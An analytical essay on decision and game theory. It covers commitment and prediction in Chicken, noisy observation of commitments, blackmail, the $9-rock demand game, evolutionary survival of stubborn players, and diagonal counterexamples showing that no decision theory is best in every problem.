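Row may not know which kind of predictor Column is. Suppose there is a probability c that Column never yields, and that otherwise Column predicts Row's move perfectly and best-responds. Swerving then gives Row −1 in either case, while going straight has an expected payoff of (1 − c) − 10c, or 1 − 11c. Going straight is better only if c is below 2/11, or about 18%. Row therefore needs to be confident about Column's policy as well as its accuracy.

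The essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that people too readily assume an opponent will adapt to their policy. Row refuses to let its policy depend on Column's, because Row doesn't want Column to exploit it, but Column could reason the same way. Being updateless doesn't solve this, because two agents who both ignore anything that would weaken their bargaining position are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, and they crash if both have committed to going straight.

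### Brams's paradox of omniscience

*The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of political scientist Steven Brams's 1983 book about games between a superior being and an ordinary person, presents the extreme case, in which the superior being foresees the person's choice and the person knows it. In Chicken, the person can go straight, confident that the superior being will foresee this and swerve. The person gets the best result and the superior being gets a worse one, because the superior being is omniscient. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

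The example with accuracy p gives the same result as Brams when p is 100%: Row gets 1 and the perfect predictor gets −1. It also shows why Brams requires P to know about SB's omniscience. If Row mistakenly thought Column was guessing, Row would expect −4.5 from going straight and −0.5 from swerving. Row would swerve, and the omniscient Column would foresee it and win. But the paradox doesn't require omniscience. With these payoffs, a forecaster who is right 84% of the time does worse than one who tosses a coin, provided Row knows the forecaster's accuracy.

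The result is also rare. Brams considers the 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Chicken and five others are the only ones in which P gets the best outcome and SB an inferior one because SB is omniscient and P knows it. In two more, P still does better than SB but gets only the second-best outcome, and both players would prefer a different one.

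Brams suggests that SB may lose because it knows the future. That seems a little too general, since foreseeing P's choice would do SB no harm if P knew that SB would go straight regardless. SB loses because it foresees P's choice and always picks the best response to it. Once SB foresees that P will go straight, swerving is the better act, since −1 beats −10. But being known to swerve in that situation is a worse policy than being known to go straight.

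Brams's own solution is to change the rules so that players can take turns switching after their first choices, and to assume that they look several moves ahead. Mutual swerving is then stable in Chicken. These rules suit disputes in which either side can escalate and then back down, but two drivers who have crashed have no further moves. Brams describes such results in the closing chapter of *Superior Beings* as conceptual guides without empirical support. For Chicken, they show that better prediction can hurt a player who is known to best-respond, but not that omniscience is a handicap in general.

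### When the commitment is hard to see

In the calculations above, Column treats its forecast as certain. A more careful opponent would allow for error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that a first mover loses its advantage if the second mover sees its action with slight noise.

His example, with the payoffs as Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives them, can be read as a market with two firms:

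| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, the leader produces the normal amount because that is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower also produces the normal amount, and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's output first, the leader produces a lot, the follower responds by producing little, and the leader gets 5.

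Now suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is right 99% of the time. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to produce a lot. In such an equilibrium, the follower would already know the leader's output, so it would attribute a report of normal output to error and still produce little. But if no report can change what the follower does, the leader does better by secretly producing the normal amount, which brings 6 instead of 5. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from the simultaneous game, in which the follower ignores the report and the leader gets 4. The same argument works if the report is wrong once in a billion times.

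Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. The game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. With 99% accuracy, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. The follower always believes a report of high output. The leader produces the normal amount exactly as often as the report is wrong, so a report of normal output is equally likely to be true or mistaken. After such a report, the follower is indifferent between its two options and produces the normal amount about 51% of the time, which is just often enough that the leader gains nothing by producing the normal amount more often. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99, only 0.01 less than with perfect observation. Turocy calculates that this equilibrium exists in Bagwell's example whenever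 the report is at least 75% accurate.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which the leader produces a lot only 1% of the time, so the two sides also disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens adapt a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one favouring the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that, except for special payoffs, at least one sensible outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives when the noise is small. By contrast, Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, model populations of players who gradually switch to more successful strategies. Nearly all the learning processes they study can lead to the outcome in which the leader has no advantage, and typically that is the only long-run result. The exception is a process in which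 players always move towards the exact best response, but they consider its assumptions about players' knowledge somewhat unrealistic.

Huck and Müller tested the dispute on students, who played for similar payoffs in German marks and changed partners every round. Each of the main groups had 20 leaders.

| Accuracy of the report | Leaders who committed, round 1 | Leaders who committed, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
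| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With noisy reports, more leaders committed as they gained experience, the opposite of what Bagwell's result predicts. In a further session with 90% accuracy and ten rounds, 9 of the 11 leaders committed in each of the last three rounds. Followers mostly acted as if the reports were accurate. When a report indicated that the leader had committed, they made the reply that Bagwell's equilibrium requires in only 16 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller conclude that the first mover keeps its power. That seems right for experienced players of this game. But followers rarely saw a report that the leader had not committed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they randomise as the mixed equilibrium requires.

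Noise threatens a first mover's advantage, and in many standard games the advantage also disappears if the follower has to pay a small cost to see the leader's move, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep to the commitment. The paper adds that the advantage returns if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which the follower pays more for a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

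Bagwell's argument applies less strongly to Chicken than to his own example. In that example, the leader wants the follower to believe it has produced a lot, but would rather produce less. In Chicken, Row still wants to go straight after persuading Column to swerve. The outcome in which Row wins is therefore already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and it remains one when Column's observation is noisy. But the noise means Row can't be sure of reaching it, because in another equilibrium Row swerves and Column always goes straight, dismissing any sign that Row won't swerve as a mistake.

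Whether Column would dismiss a forecast depends on what it believed beforehand. Column should swerve if the chance that Row is going straight is above 1/10. If a 99% accurate forecast predicts that Row will go straight, Column should swerve unless it previously thought the chance of that was below about 1/900. If Column previously thought the chance was above 11/12, it should swerve even when the forecast predicts that Row will give way. A driver with a reputation for going straight therefore gains even when Column's forecast is wrong.

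### Threats and the policy of refusing

The payoffs of Chicken also describe a simple form of blackmail. A threatener demands 1 from a victim and says that both will lose 10 if the victim refuses. If the threatener makes no threat, both get 0. If the victim pays, the threatener gets 1 and the victim gets −1.

Once the victim has refused, the threatener loses 10 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. A victim who expects her to do what is best for her at that point can safely refuse. To make the threat credible, she needs something that will make her act anyway. A machine could carry it out automatically, she might need to impress later victims, or she might be furious enough to accept the loss. Schelling distinguishes threats that are persuasive in themselves from threats that somebody has to make persuasive. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed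 that he had first checked whether it was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a matter of policy, and a potential aggressor could more easily doubt a threat of that kind. If the other side believes a threat, it may not matter how much carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. Schelling notes that pedestrians who cross against the lights deter trucks by walking in front of them.

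But a credible threat isn't necessarily profitable. Suppose the threatener has bound herself to carry out every threat, gaining 1 if the victim gives in and losing 10 if the victim refuses. If victims give in with probability r, she expects r − 10(1 − r) from each threat, which is positive only if r is above 10/11. If one victim in ten refuses and she can't tell which, she loses 0.1 per threat on average and would do better to stop, which would also protect the victims who would have given in. Threats are much harder to discourage when she loses little by carrying them out. If she loses only 0.1 instead of 10, threatening is profitable as long as more than one victim in eleven gives in.

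Prediction makes refusal more valuable to the individual victim. Suppose the threatener forecasts each victim's response with accuracy p, threatens only those she expects to pay, and carries out the threat whenever a victim refuses. A victim with a policy of paying is threatened with probability p and has an expected payoff of −p. A victim with a policy of refusing is threatened only when the forecast is wrong and has an expected payoff of −10(1 − p). Refusing is therefore the better policy when p is above 10/11. This is the same reasoning as in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, and it has the same drawback once a threat has arrived.

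Refusing to pay works by removing the threatener's motive, so it fails if her threat never depended on the victim's response. She may have committed herself before she knew anything about the victim's policy, or she may enjoy causing harm enough to do it at a loss. Suppose a proportion c of threateners threaten everyone and always follow through, and the rest are perfect predictors who threaten only those who will pay. A victim who refuses has an expected payoff of −10c, while one who pays gets −1, because every threatener targets payers. Refusing is therefore better only if c is less than 1/10.

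The game's structure doesn't favour the victim's commitment over the threatener's. Each is trying to make the other adapt, the victim by never paying and the threatener by never relenting. If the victim could recognise the threateners who are already committed, paying only them would limit the damage, but every other threatener would then have a reason to commit too.

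## The ultimatum game against a rock that demands $9

The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses an ultimatum game against a rock to argue that every decision procedure does worse than some rival in some problem. The rock can't adapt, like a driver in Chicken who can't swerve and so does well against one who adapts.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. The post uses a symmetrical version. Each player names a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the two numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise both get nothing. Economists call this kind of game a Nash demand game.

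Any two demands that add up to exactly $10 form a Nash equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get nothing and a player who asked for less would get less. There are nine such pairs, so we learn little about who gets what from knowing that the players are in equilibrium. Playing for the security level doesn't help either. That level is $0, because an opponent who demands $10 leaves the other player with nothing, whatever that player does.

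### Why no procedure is best in every problem

Suppose a rock with "$9" painted on it replaces one player, and the number counts as the rock's demand. The other player gets $1 by demanding $1 and nothing by demanding more. The proof considers two cases for any agent X that knows the game and its opponent.

In one case, X always names $1 against the $9 rock, so the rock gets $9 when it plays X. When X plays a copy of itself, the two share at most $10 and neither has an advantage, so X gets at most $5 on average, however the copies reason and whatever they can predict about each other. If they could tell themselves apart, for instance by who sits on the left, one might get $9 and the other $1, but X would still average at most $5 over the two seats. The $9 rock therefore does better than X at the problem of playing against X.

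In the other case, X sometimes names more than $1 against the $9 rock. If X names $1 with probability r, its expected payoff is r dollars, which is less than $1. A rock marked $1 would get $1 every time, so it does better than X in this problem.

Every agent falls under one case or the other, so no procedure can be best against every opponent in a class that includes the $9 rock and a copy of the procedure.

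One commenter objected that a rational agent only has to do as well as any other agent would in its place, not as well as its opponent. The proof already compares X with a rival in the same position against the same opponent. But the commenter was right that the $9 rock does poorly overall, because it gets nothing against another $9 rock. The table below gives the row player's payoffs when X foresees a rock's demand, takes whatever is left, and splits the money equally with a copy of itself.

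| | Against $1 rock | Against $5 rock | Against $9 rock | Against X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $5 rock | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| $9 rock | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| X | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

None of the rocks dominates X, which gets the highest payoff against all three rocks but not against itself. Another agent, Y, could do better against X by insisting on $9 from it while treating rocks as X does. But Y also gives in to the $9 rock, so the rock gets $9 against Y, while Y gets at most $5 against itself. Each improved agent is also a new opponent, and the proof applies to it again.

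Another commenter wondered whether this was just a no-free-lunch theorem, since for any computable procedure someone could build an environment that predicts its output and responds in the most damaging way. The post's author accepted the label. But the proof is more interesting than that label suggests, because its two opponents are a copy of X and a rock, neither of which was built to do harm.

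### Why an agent can't become the rock

The post applies this argument to LDT. Against an LDT agent, a CDT agent gets only $1, because the LDT agent demands $9 and the CDT agent accepts the rest. A second LDT agent gets at most $5. The rock gets $9, because the LDT agent would gain nothing by refusing it. The post opens with a line from Arbital about not rejecting the "offer" of a field that yields an unfair amount of grain. Like the size of the harvest, the number on the rock doesn't depend on whether anyone would refuse it.

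Copying the rock doesn't work against an LDT agent because, according to the post, "only a truly natural $9 rock can win." A player who copies the rock demands $9 only because LDT agents give way to rocks, so the LDT agent does better with a policy of refusing. It would also refuse a robot built for the same purpose, just as a victim would refuse blackmail by the same reasoning.

An LDT agent can follow this policy only if it can tell where a demand comes from. Suppose it mistakes a manufactured rock for a natural one with probability m, and otherwise refuses the demand. Someone who sends such a rock expects 9m dollars, while an equal split would bring $5, so sending the rock earns more if m is above 5/9, or about 56%.

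The author thinks the example refutes the common intuition that an LDT agent never regrets its decision theory because it can copy any procedure that does better. Here the LDT agent sees that the rock does better but can't profit by copying it, because its opponent knows that it had a choice, so it would rather have been a rock all along. But a commenter pointed out that a designer who replaced an LDT agent with a $9 rock for this reason would expect slightly less than $5. The LDT agent therefore does no worse than anything else the designer could have chosen. If optimal means that a procedure's user has no reason to replace it, LDT can be optimal in this game, even though a natural rock earns more.

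### Is the rock a fair rival?

Some commenters thought the problem was unfair, because an LDT agent responds to the algorithm behind a demand as well as to the demand itself. The post's author replied that if playing against an LDT agent isn't a fair problem, an LDT agent shouldn't count as a fair agent. Otherwise, LDT would be called the best theory for a class that excludes LDT agents. The author proposes allowing an agent only if playing against it is also an allowed problem. The proof then works for every allowed agent, as long as the rocks are allowed too. The proposal seems reasonable, because defenders of LDT rely heavily on its success against copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma and so can hardly object to problems that involve copies.

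The objection that the game is unfair also works only for an agent whose response depends on why its opponent demands $9, as an LDT agent's does. Suppose X instead gives in to anyone it correctly expects to demand $9, whatever the reason. The payoffs against X then depend only on actual and predicted demands, so the game is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, and the $9 rock still does better than X. LDT's defenders can consistently call the rock's game against an LDT agent unfair, but their claim that LDT is the best theory for fair problems then doesn't cover some games against LDT agents.

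One commenter objected that nothing can be more or less rational than a rock, because a rock has no preferences and gains nothing from $9. If somebody wrote the number and put the rock there, the commenter argued, that person is the real player and is trying to manipulate the LDT agent. The commenter also said that doing better in one case doesn't make a choice more rational, just as buying a lottery ticket isn't rational because the ticket happens to win. The lottery comparison is weak, because the agent in the proof knows its opponent, while a ticket buyer doesn't know the winning number. The commenter is right that a rock can't be called rational, but this doesn't affect which procedure is best to have. A person who likes money but is too stubborn to consider any demand other than $9 follows the same procedure as the rock and benefits from the winnings.

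Many decision theorists would not find her success paradoxical. Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, on the standard view, it is sometimes better to be irrational. The post's conclusion that no agent is rational in every problem depends on equating rationality with winning. The post suggests that one could instead define rationality as following LDT, which its author still suspects is the best theory so far.

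Another commenter called the result an important theorem and said that no decision theory is perfect, especially against "equal-or-better opponents". The commenter summarized this as "the better predictor wins", which doesn't fit the example, since the rock gets $9 without predicting anything and X gets only $1 despite predicting the rock's demand perfectly. The commenter's added point that these cases depend on who makes a credible commitment first fits better. A second participant replied that being hard to predict can be a disadvantage, since some agents cooperate only with those whose cooperation they can prove.

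The phrase "equal-or-better" is also misleading here. The proof uses one opponent exactly as strong as X and another that can't think at all, so it would still hold if nobody ever met a stronger opponent.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop LDT, suggested a policy for unfair demands as an answer to agents who race to commit first. It doesn't require knowing where the demands come from. He considers $5 fair, so if someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so gains nothing by demanding more than a fair share. In general, he accepts a demand for d dollars, where d is above 5, with a probability just under 5/d. In the symmetrical game, accepting a demand means naming the remainder, and refusing means naming more.

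| Demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Demander expects (just under) | Responder expects (just under) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Refusing every unfair demand would also discourage demanders, but it would lose more money when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, someone who demands $6 because they think it is fair still reaches an agreement about five times in six.

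A commenter on the post thought this policy answered the argument, because the $9 rock now gets slightly less than $5, no more than an LDT agent could get. That deals with the case in which X always gives way, but the post's author replied that the policy falls under the other case. Against the $9 rock, a responder who accepts just under 5/9 of the time gets about $0.56, while a $1 rock gets $1. An agent could accept every demand from natural rocks and apply Yudkowsky's policy to everyone else, but natural rocks would then get $9 from it again.

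The policy costs the responder about $0.44 on average when the demander is immovable, and gains money when it leads the demander to ask for less. Suppose a share f of those who would demand $9 from a responder who always accepts are immovable, and the rest can foresee the responder's policy and will ask for $5 if demanding $9 wouldn't pay. A responder who always accepts gets $1 from each of them. One who follows Yudkowsky's policy expects 5/9 of a dollar from each immovable demander and $5 from each of the others, for an average of 5f/9 + 5(1 − f). By this calculation, which isn't Yudkowsky's, the policy does better than always accepting if f is below 90%.

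The next table adds one responder who always refuses less than $5, and another who can tell the two kinds of demander apart and gives in only to the kind that cannot change its demand.

| Share of demanders who are immovable | Always give way | Yudkowsky's policy | Always refuse | Tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.78 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
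| 80% | $1.00 | $1.44 | $1.00 | $1.80 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.40 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.56 | $0.00 | $1.00 |

A responder who can't tell the demanders apart should therefore use Yudkowsky's policy rather than always give way, unless nearly all of them are immovable. But the figures depend on each demander who isn't immovable knowing which responder it faces. They also leave out any effect of responders' behavior on the share of immovable demanders, although giving way to stubbornness may well produce more of it.

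### Stubborn players in evolutionary models

Economists study that possibility with models in which successful types multiply. *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior* (Banerjee and Weibull, 1995) describes a population where some individuals play a fixed strategy and others optimise. According to *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009), the optimisers in this model know either their opponent's strategy or only how common each strategy is in the population. Whether rocks survive in the $10 game depends on which of these the optimisers know.

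Suppose a share s of the population are $9 rocks, and the rest are optimisers who recognise their opponents. Optimisers accept $1 from rocks and split the $10 equally with each other. When individuals meet at random, a rock gets $9 from each optimiser and nothing from another rock, so it averages 9(1 − s). An optimiser averages s + 5(1 − s). These averages are equal when s is 80%. Rocks do better below that share and optimisers do better above it, so the population settles at four rocks to every optimiser. At that point, 64% of meetings are between two rocks, so everyone averages only $1.80, compared with $5 in a population of only optimisers.

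If optimisers can't recognise rocks, rare rocks die out. Let s be the rocks' share of the population. An optimiser who asks everyone for $5 expects $5(1 − s), while one who asks for $1 gets $1. As long as s is below 80% and optimisers expect each other to ask for $5, asking for $5 is best, and a rock gets nothing from anybody. So rocks succeed because optimisers can recognise them.

Economists have found the same pattern in many other games. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) write that the literature suggests evolution favours agents who maximise their own payoff only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, such agents are evolutionarily unstable in virtually all games. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) show that in almost every game,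 almost any distortion of a player's real payoffs benefits her to some extent because of how opponents react to it. Someone who hates to receive less than $9 has distorted preferences, and she ends up with more money than someone who cares only about money. This also answers the complaint that a rock has no preferences, since a player with the right preferences can make the same demand as the rock and hold to it.

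Simple players can also survive without exploiting anybody. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, set "dumb" players, who always use one strategy, against a hierarchy of smarter players who anticipate the play of everyone below them. In games where this reasoning leaves only one sensible strategy, the dumb players who happen to use it survive alongside the smart ones, because "being right is just as good as being smart". They only match the smart players, whereas a rare $9 rock earns more than the optimisers around it. One version of Mohlin's model is closer to the rock's situation, because sophisticated players can see how their less sophisticated opponents reason and adapt to them. In games such as Hawk-Dove, which has the same structure as Chicken, every type survives except the one that chooses at random. Mohlin gets this result without assuming that extra reasoning lowers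 the sophisticated players' payoffs.

Yudkowsky's policy would keep rocks out of a population if everyone followed it. Suppose everyone accepts a $9 demand 55% of the time. A rare rock then averages $4.95 and everyone else about $5, so rocks dwindle. But players who always give way do just as well when there are no rocks, so they can become more common by chance. Once they make up more than about 1.2% of the population, a rare rock averages more than $5 and rocks start to spread. In each meeting with a rock, a player who gives way gets $1 and a follower of Yudkowsky's policy expects only $0.55, so selection then favours giving way. Refusing lowers the refuser's own earnings, while everyone benefits from there being fewer rocks. Demanders who can foresee an individual's policy don't create this problem, because they make the better offer to the individual who would refuse.

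Recognising other players doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, Banerjee and Weibull (1993) studied populations whose members can adjust their behaviour to an opponent's visible type. They found that inefficient equilibria can be weakly stable and that efficient ones can be unstable.

This matters when interpreting evolutionary contests between decision theories. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete directly against other theories and also reports that it performs well in classical games. Topper proposes judging the theories by how effectively they maximise expected utility rather than by their metaphysics. That test is sensible, but its result depends on who else is in the population. In the $10 game, optimisers who split equally with each other get $5 each as long as there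 are no rocks in the population.

Evolution also blurs the distinction between natural and manufactured rocks that an LDT agent relies on. Nobody chooses to inherit stubbornness in order to exploit LDT agents, which suggests that the agent should accept the remaining $1, as it would from a natural rock. But the stubbornness may be common only because earlier players gave in to it, and an LDT agent usually refuses demands that exist because players give in to them.

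## Boxes filled according to what a named decision theory would do

The argument from the $9 rock needs a second player whose demand the agent has to answer, but a simpler construction uses only boxes. Somebody works out what a particular decision theory recommends, fills the boxes accordingly and leaves. An agent, who may or may not follow that theory, then chooses among them. For any decision theory, it seems possible to fill the boxes so that its followers get less money than someone else would.

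### Two problems for timeless decision theory

In 2012, the user drnickbone posted two problems of this kind on the forum LessWrong, in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. They are meant to challenge timeless decision theory (TDT), a member of the LDT family. Both involve Omega, a truthful and very reliable being who appears in many puzzles about prediction.

In the first problem, Omega puts $1,000 in box A, as in Newcomb's problem. To decide what to put in box B, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega puts $1,000,000 in B if the simulated agent takes only B, and leaves B empty if it takes both boxes. Omega explains all this to the real agent but doesn't reveal what the simulated agent did.

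A TDT agent reasons that its own choice and the simulated agent's come from the same procedure in the same situation, so they must match. It therefore takes only B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. So does an EDT agent, because it can work out that the simulated agent took only B, and its own choice is no evidence about what a TDT agent would do. The gap here is only $1,000, but Omega could put up to $1,000,000 in box A, and the CDT and EDT agents would then get up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

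The post contrasts this with a plainly unfair problem called Discrimination, in which Omega leaves B empty if the agent in the room runs TDT. In the first problem, Omega never examines the agent in the room. Anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and anyone who takes only B gets $1,000,000, whatever their reasons.

The second problem has ten boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega works out how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. A TDT agent's chance of winning is therefore the smallest of its ten probabilities. These add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10, and only when all ten are equal. The TDT agent therefore chooses uniformly at random and wins 10% of the time. Any other agent can follow this reasoning, see that Omega must have used the tie-break, and take box 1, which is certain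 to contain the $1,000,000. With 100 boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 1%.

This depends on Omega being able to recognise an exact tie. One commenter suggested that Omega might only be able to run the simulation many times and count the results. Chance would then decide which box had the lowest count, and nobody would know which box held the money. The reply was that Omega could prove from the program's code that the probabilities are equal, or could treat the boxes as tied if a billion runs showed no significant difference. Either method would let the other agents win again.

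A different puzzle from the comments shows the effect of naming a theory. Omega simulates whoever is about to choose between two boxes and puts $100 in the one the simulated agent doesn't take. This is a version of Death in Damascus with money as the payoff. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin Omega can't predict expects $50, and no agent can do better. In the ten-box problem, a TDT agent also does best by choosing at random, but any other agent in its place can collect the full prize.

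### Telling oneself apart from the simulation

In the first problem, every agent except a TDT agent knows that it isn't the simulated agent. A TDT agent might try to get the same information. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment in the code that gives the program's name, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice can't rule out being the simulated agent and takes only box B. Bob can see that its code differs from Alice's, so it can take both boxes without implying that the simulated Alice does the same. The two programs might still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against each other, because their situations are symmetrical and each sees that the other differs from it only in name.

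This solves the problem for Bob but not for TDT, because Omega could simulate Bob instead, and Alice would then profit. Omega could also keep the code secret and reveal only that the simulated agent ran some version of TDT, which would leave both programs unsure whether they were in the simulation. Another worry in the post is that programs which look for such differences would end up cooperating only with exact copies of themselves, and so lose much of what makes TDT attractive.

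A TDT agent who expected to meet the first problem might also rewrite itself as a CDT agent beforehand. Whether this works depends on when the simulation starts. If Omega simulates an agent that still runs TDT when it reaches the boxes, the real agent gains $1,000 by rewriting itself. TDT then also fails the test of being a procedure its user has no reason to replace. If Omega starts the simulation before the rewriting, the simulated agent also rewrites itself and takes both boxes, so the real agent finds B empty.

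In another variant, Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads or a TDT agent if it lands tails. Box B is full only if the simulated agent takes B alone. A TDT agent still takes only B, which is full half the time, so it expects $500,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and expects $501,000. (The commenter who described the variant gives $500,500, apparently a slip.) The complaint that Omega has singled out TDT is weaker here, since Omega is just as likely to simulate CDT. TDT agents wouldn't gain by imitating CDT agents, because both simulated agents would then take both boxes and everyone would get $1,000.

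A second commenter analysed this variant as a game between two theories, each with an even chance of being the one in the simulation. With the amounts above, a follower of one theory expects the following:

| | Other theory recommends only B | Other theory recommends both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory recommends only B | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory recommends both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

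A theory's agents get $499,000 more if it recommends taking only B, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT agents finish $1,000 ahead of TDT agents, but with far less than they would have had if CDT recommended one-boxing. The commenter concluded that CDT's recommendation is a mistake that costs CDT agents less than it costs TDT agents. That seems right if the aim is to get as much as possible, but it doesn't make TDT uniformly best, because another agent in the TDT agent's place would have done better.

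### A problem for every decision theory

The ten-box problem isn't specific to TDT. A commenter pointed out that Omega could simulate any theory, and that an agent following another theory could then run the same simulation to find the prize. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a two-box version, with a proof.

The agent can take a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Let XDT be any decision theory. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it. The agent knows this rule. Skalse calls this problem DP(XDT) and shows that followers of some other theory, YDT, do better in it than followers of XDT. He assumes that XDT always permits at least one option, which leaves three cases.

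Suppose first that XDT permits taking only the transparent box. The opaque box then holds $2,000. An XDT agent gets $1,000, and a YDT agent who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.

If XDT permits only the opaque box, that box is empty. An XDT agent gets nothing, and a YDT agent who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

XDT might also permit either box, or permit choosing between them at random. The opaque box is again empty, because XDT permits taking it. An XDT agent who takes it with probability p expects $1,000 × (1 − p), while a YDT agent who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000. An XDT agent might happen to take the transparent box for certain and do equally well, but following XDT doesn't ensure this. One could amend the theory so that it requires the transparent box in DP(XDT). The amended theory, XDT+, would then do badly in its own problem, DP(XDT+). (Skalse's discussion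 of this loophole gets the boxes the wrong way round, since it has the opaque box full although XDT permits taking it, but the same reply works.)

Mathematicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each decision theory and a column for the problem built from each theory, in the same order. On the diagonal, where each theory is paired with its own problem, an agent following the theory earns less than an agent following some rival, or is at least guaranteed less. So no theory can be best on every problem. The argument also applies to a theory that gives different advice to agents with different prior beliefs, because one can build a separate problem for each set of beliefs.

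Commenters on drnickbone's post compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent, computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a larger set with its own unprovable sentence. Similarly, patching a decision theory to handle its bad problem gives a new theory with a bad problem of its own.

Whoever sets up DP(XDT) only has to compute what XDT permits, which any XDT agent must also be able to do to follow the theory. The setter doesn't have to be smarter than the agent, read its mind or even know who it is, and could fill the boxes before anyone had decided who would choose. DP(XDT) is therefore unaffected by some philosophers' doubt that anyone could reliably predict the person choosing, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem must.

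The boxes in DP(XDT) contain the same amounts for everyone, so causal decision theorists also lose one of their usual defences. In Newcomb's problem, they can say that one-boxers get rich only because the predictor gives them a fuller box.

In DP(EDT), an EDT agent who knows its own theory treats taking the opaque box as evidence that EDT permits it and that the box is therefore empty, so it takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. An LDT agent does the same in DP(LDT). A CDT agent has more trouble in DP(CDT). If it is sure that CDT forbids taking the opaque box, it should conclude that the box holds $2,000 and take it, but if it is sure that CDT permits taking it, it should take the transparent one. This is the same instability as in Death in Damascus, and the setter can't fill the box without a version of CDT that settles on an answer. Skalse's assumption that a theory always permits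 something therefore matters. It excludes a theory that permits only ratifiable acts, since some problems have none, although he notes that refinements of that theory do satisfy the assumption.

### Whether the problem is unfair

DP(XDT) appears to meet the definition in *fair problem class*, because any two agents who take the same box get the same amount. The objection that it is as unfair as Discrimination therefore seems to fail. In Discrimination, Omega checks which theory the agent in the room uses, which the definition rules out. Skalse adds that DP(XDT) is winnable, since everyone in the room, including the XDT agent, can make a better choice than XDT's.

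A defender of XDT could tighten the definition to exclude any problem whose setter simulates a particular theory. But a computation can be equivalent to running TDT without anyone labelling it as TDT. drnickbone later offered versions that never mention TDT. In one, Omega simulates a program drawn at random from some stated range of decision-making programs. In another, it simulates agents sampled from its best forecast of the future, in proportion to their numbers. If most of those agents run TDT, the TDT agent in the room does badly again. A strict rule against such problems would also exclude fairly ordinary situations. Suppose a shop sets its prices by working out what a typical customer would do. An unusual customer may get a better deal than a typical one, but it would be odd to call this unfair to typical customers.

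*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the restriction to fair problems in another way. Every problem in which somebody puts $1,000,000 in a box for users of CDT has a mirror image in which the money is for users of FDT. The essay proposes scoring each theory by its payoff in every problem, weighted by the problem's importance. If mirror images have equal weight, they cancel out, and only the fair problems affect the ranking.

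This works quite well for Skalse's problems, provided CDT gives a definite answer in DP(CDT), because a CDT agent can win DP(TDT) and a TDT agent can win DP(CDT). It works less well for drnickbone's first problem. In the mirror image, Omega simulates a CDT agent who takes both boxes, so box B is empty and everyone takes both and gets $1,000. That tie doesn't cancel TDT's loss in the original. Equal weights are also questionable. If the people who fill the boxes usually model the most common kind of agent, followers of the most common theory will face the problem that is bad for them more often than followers of other theories will face theirs.

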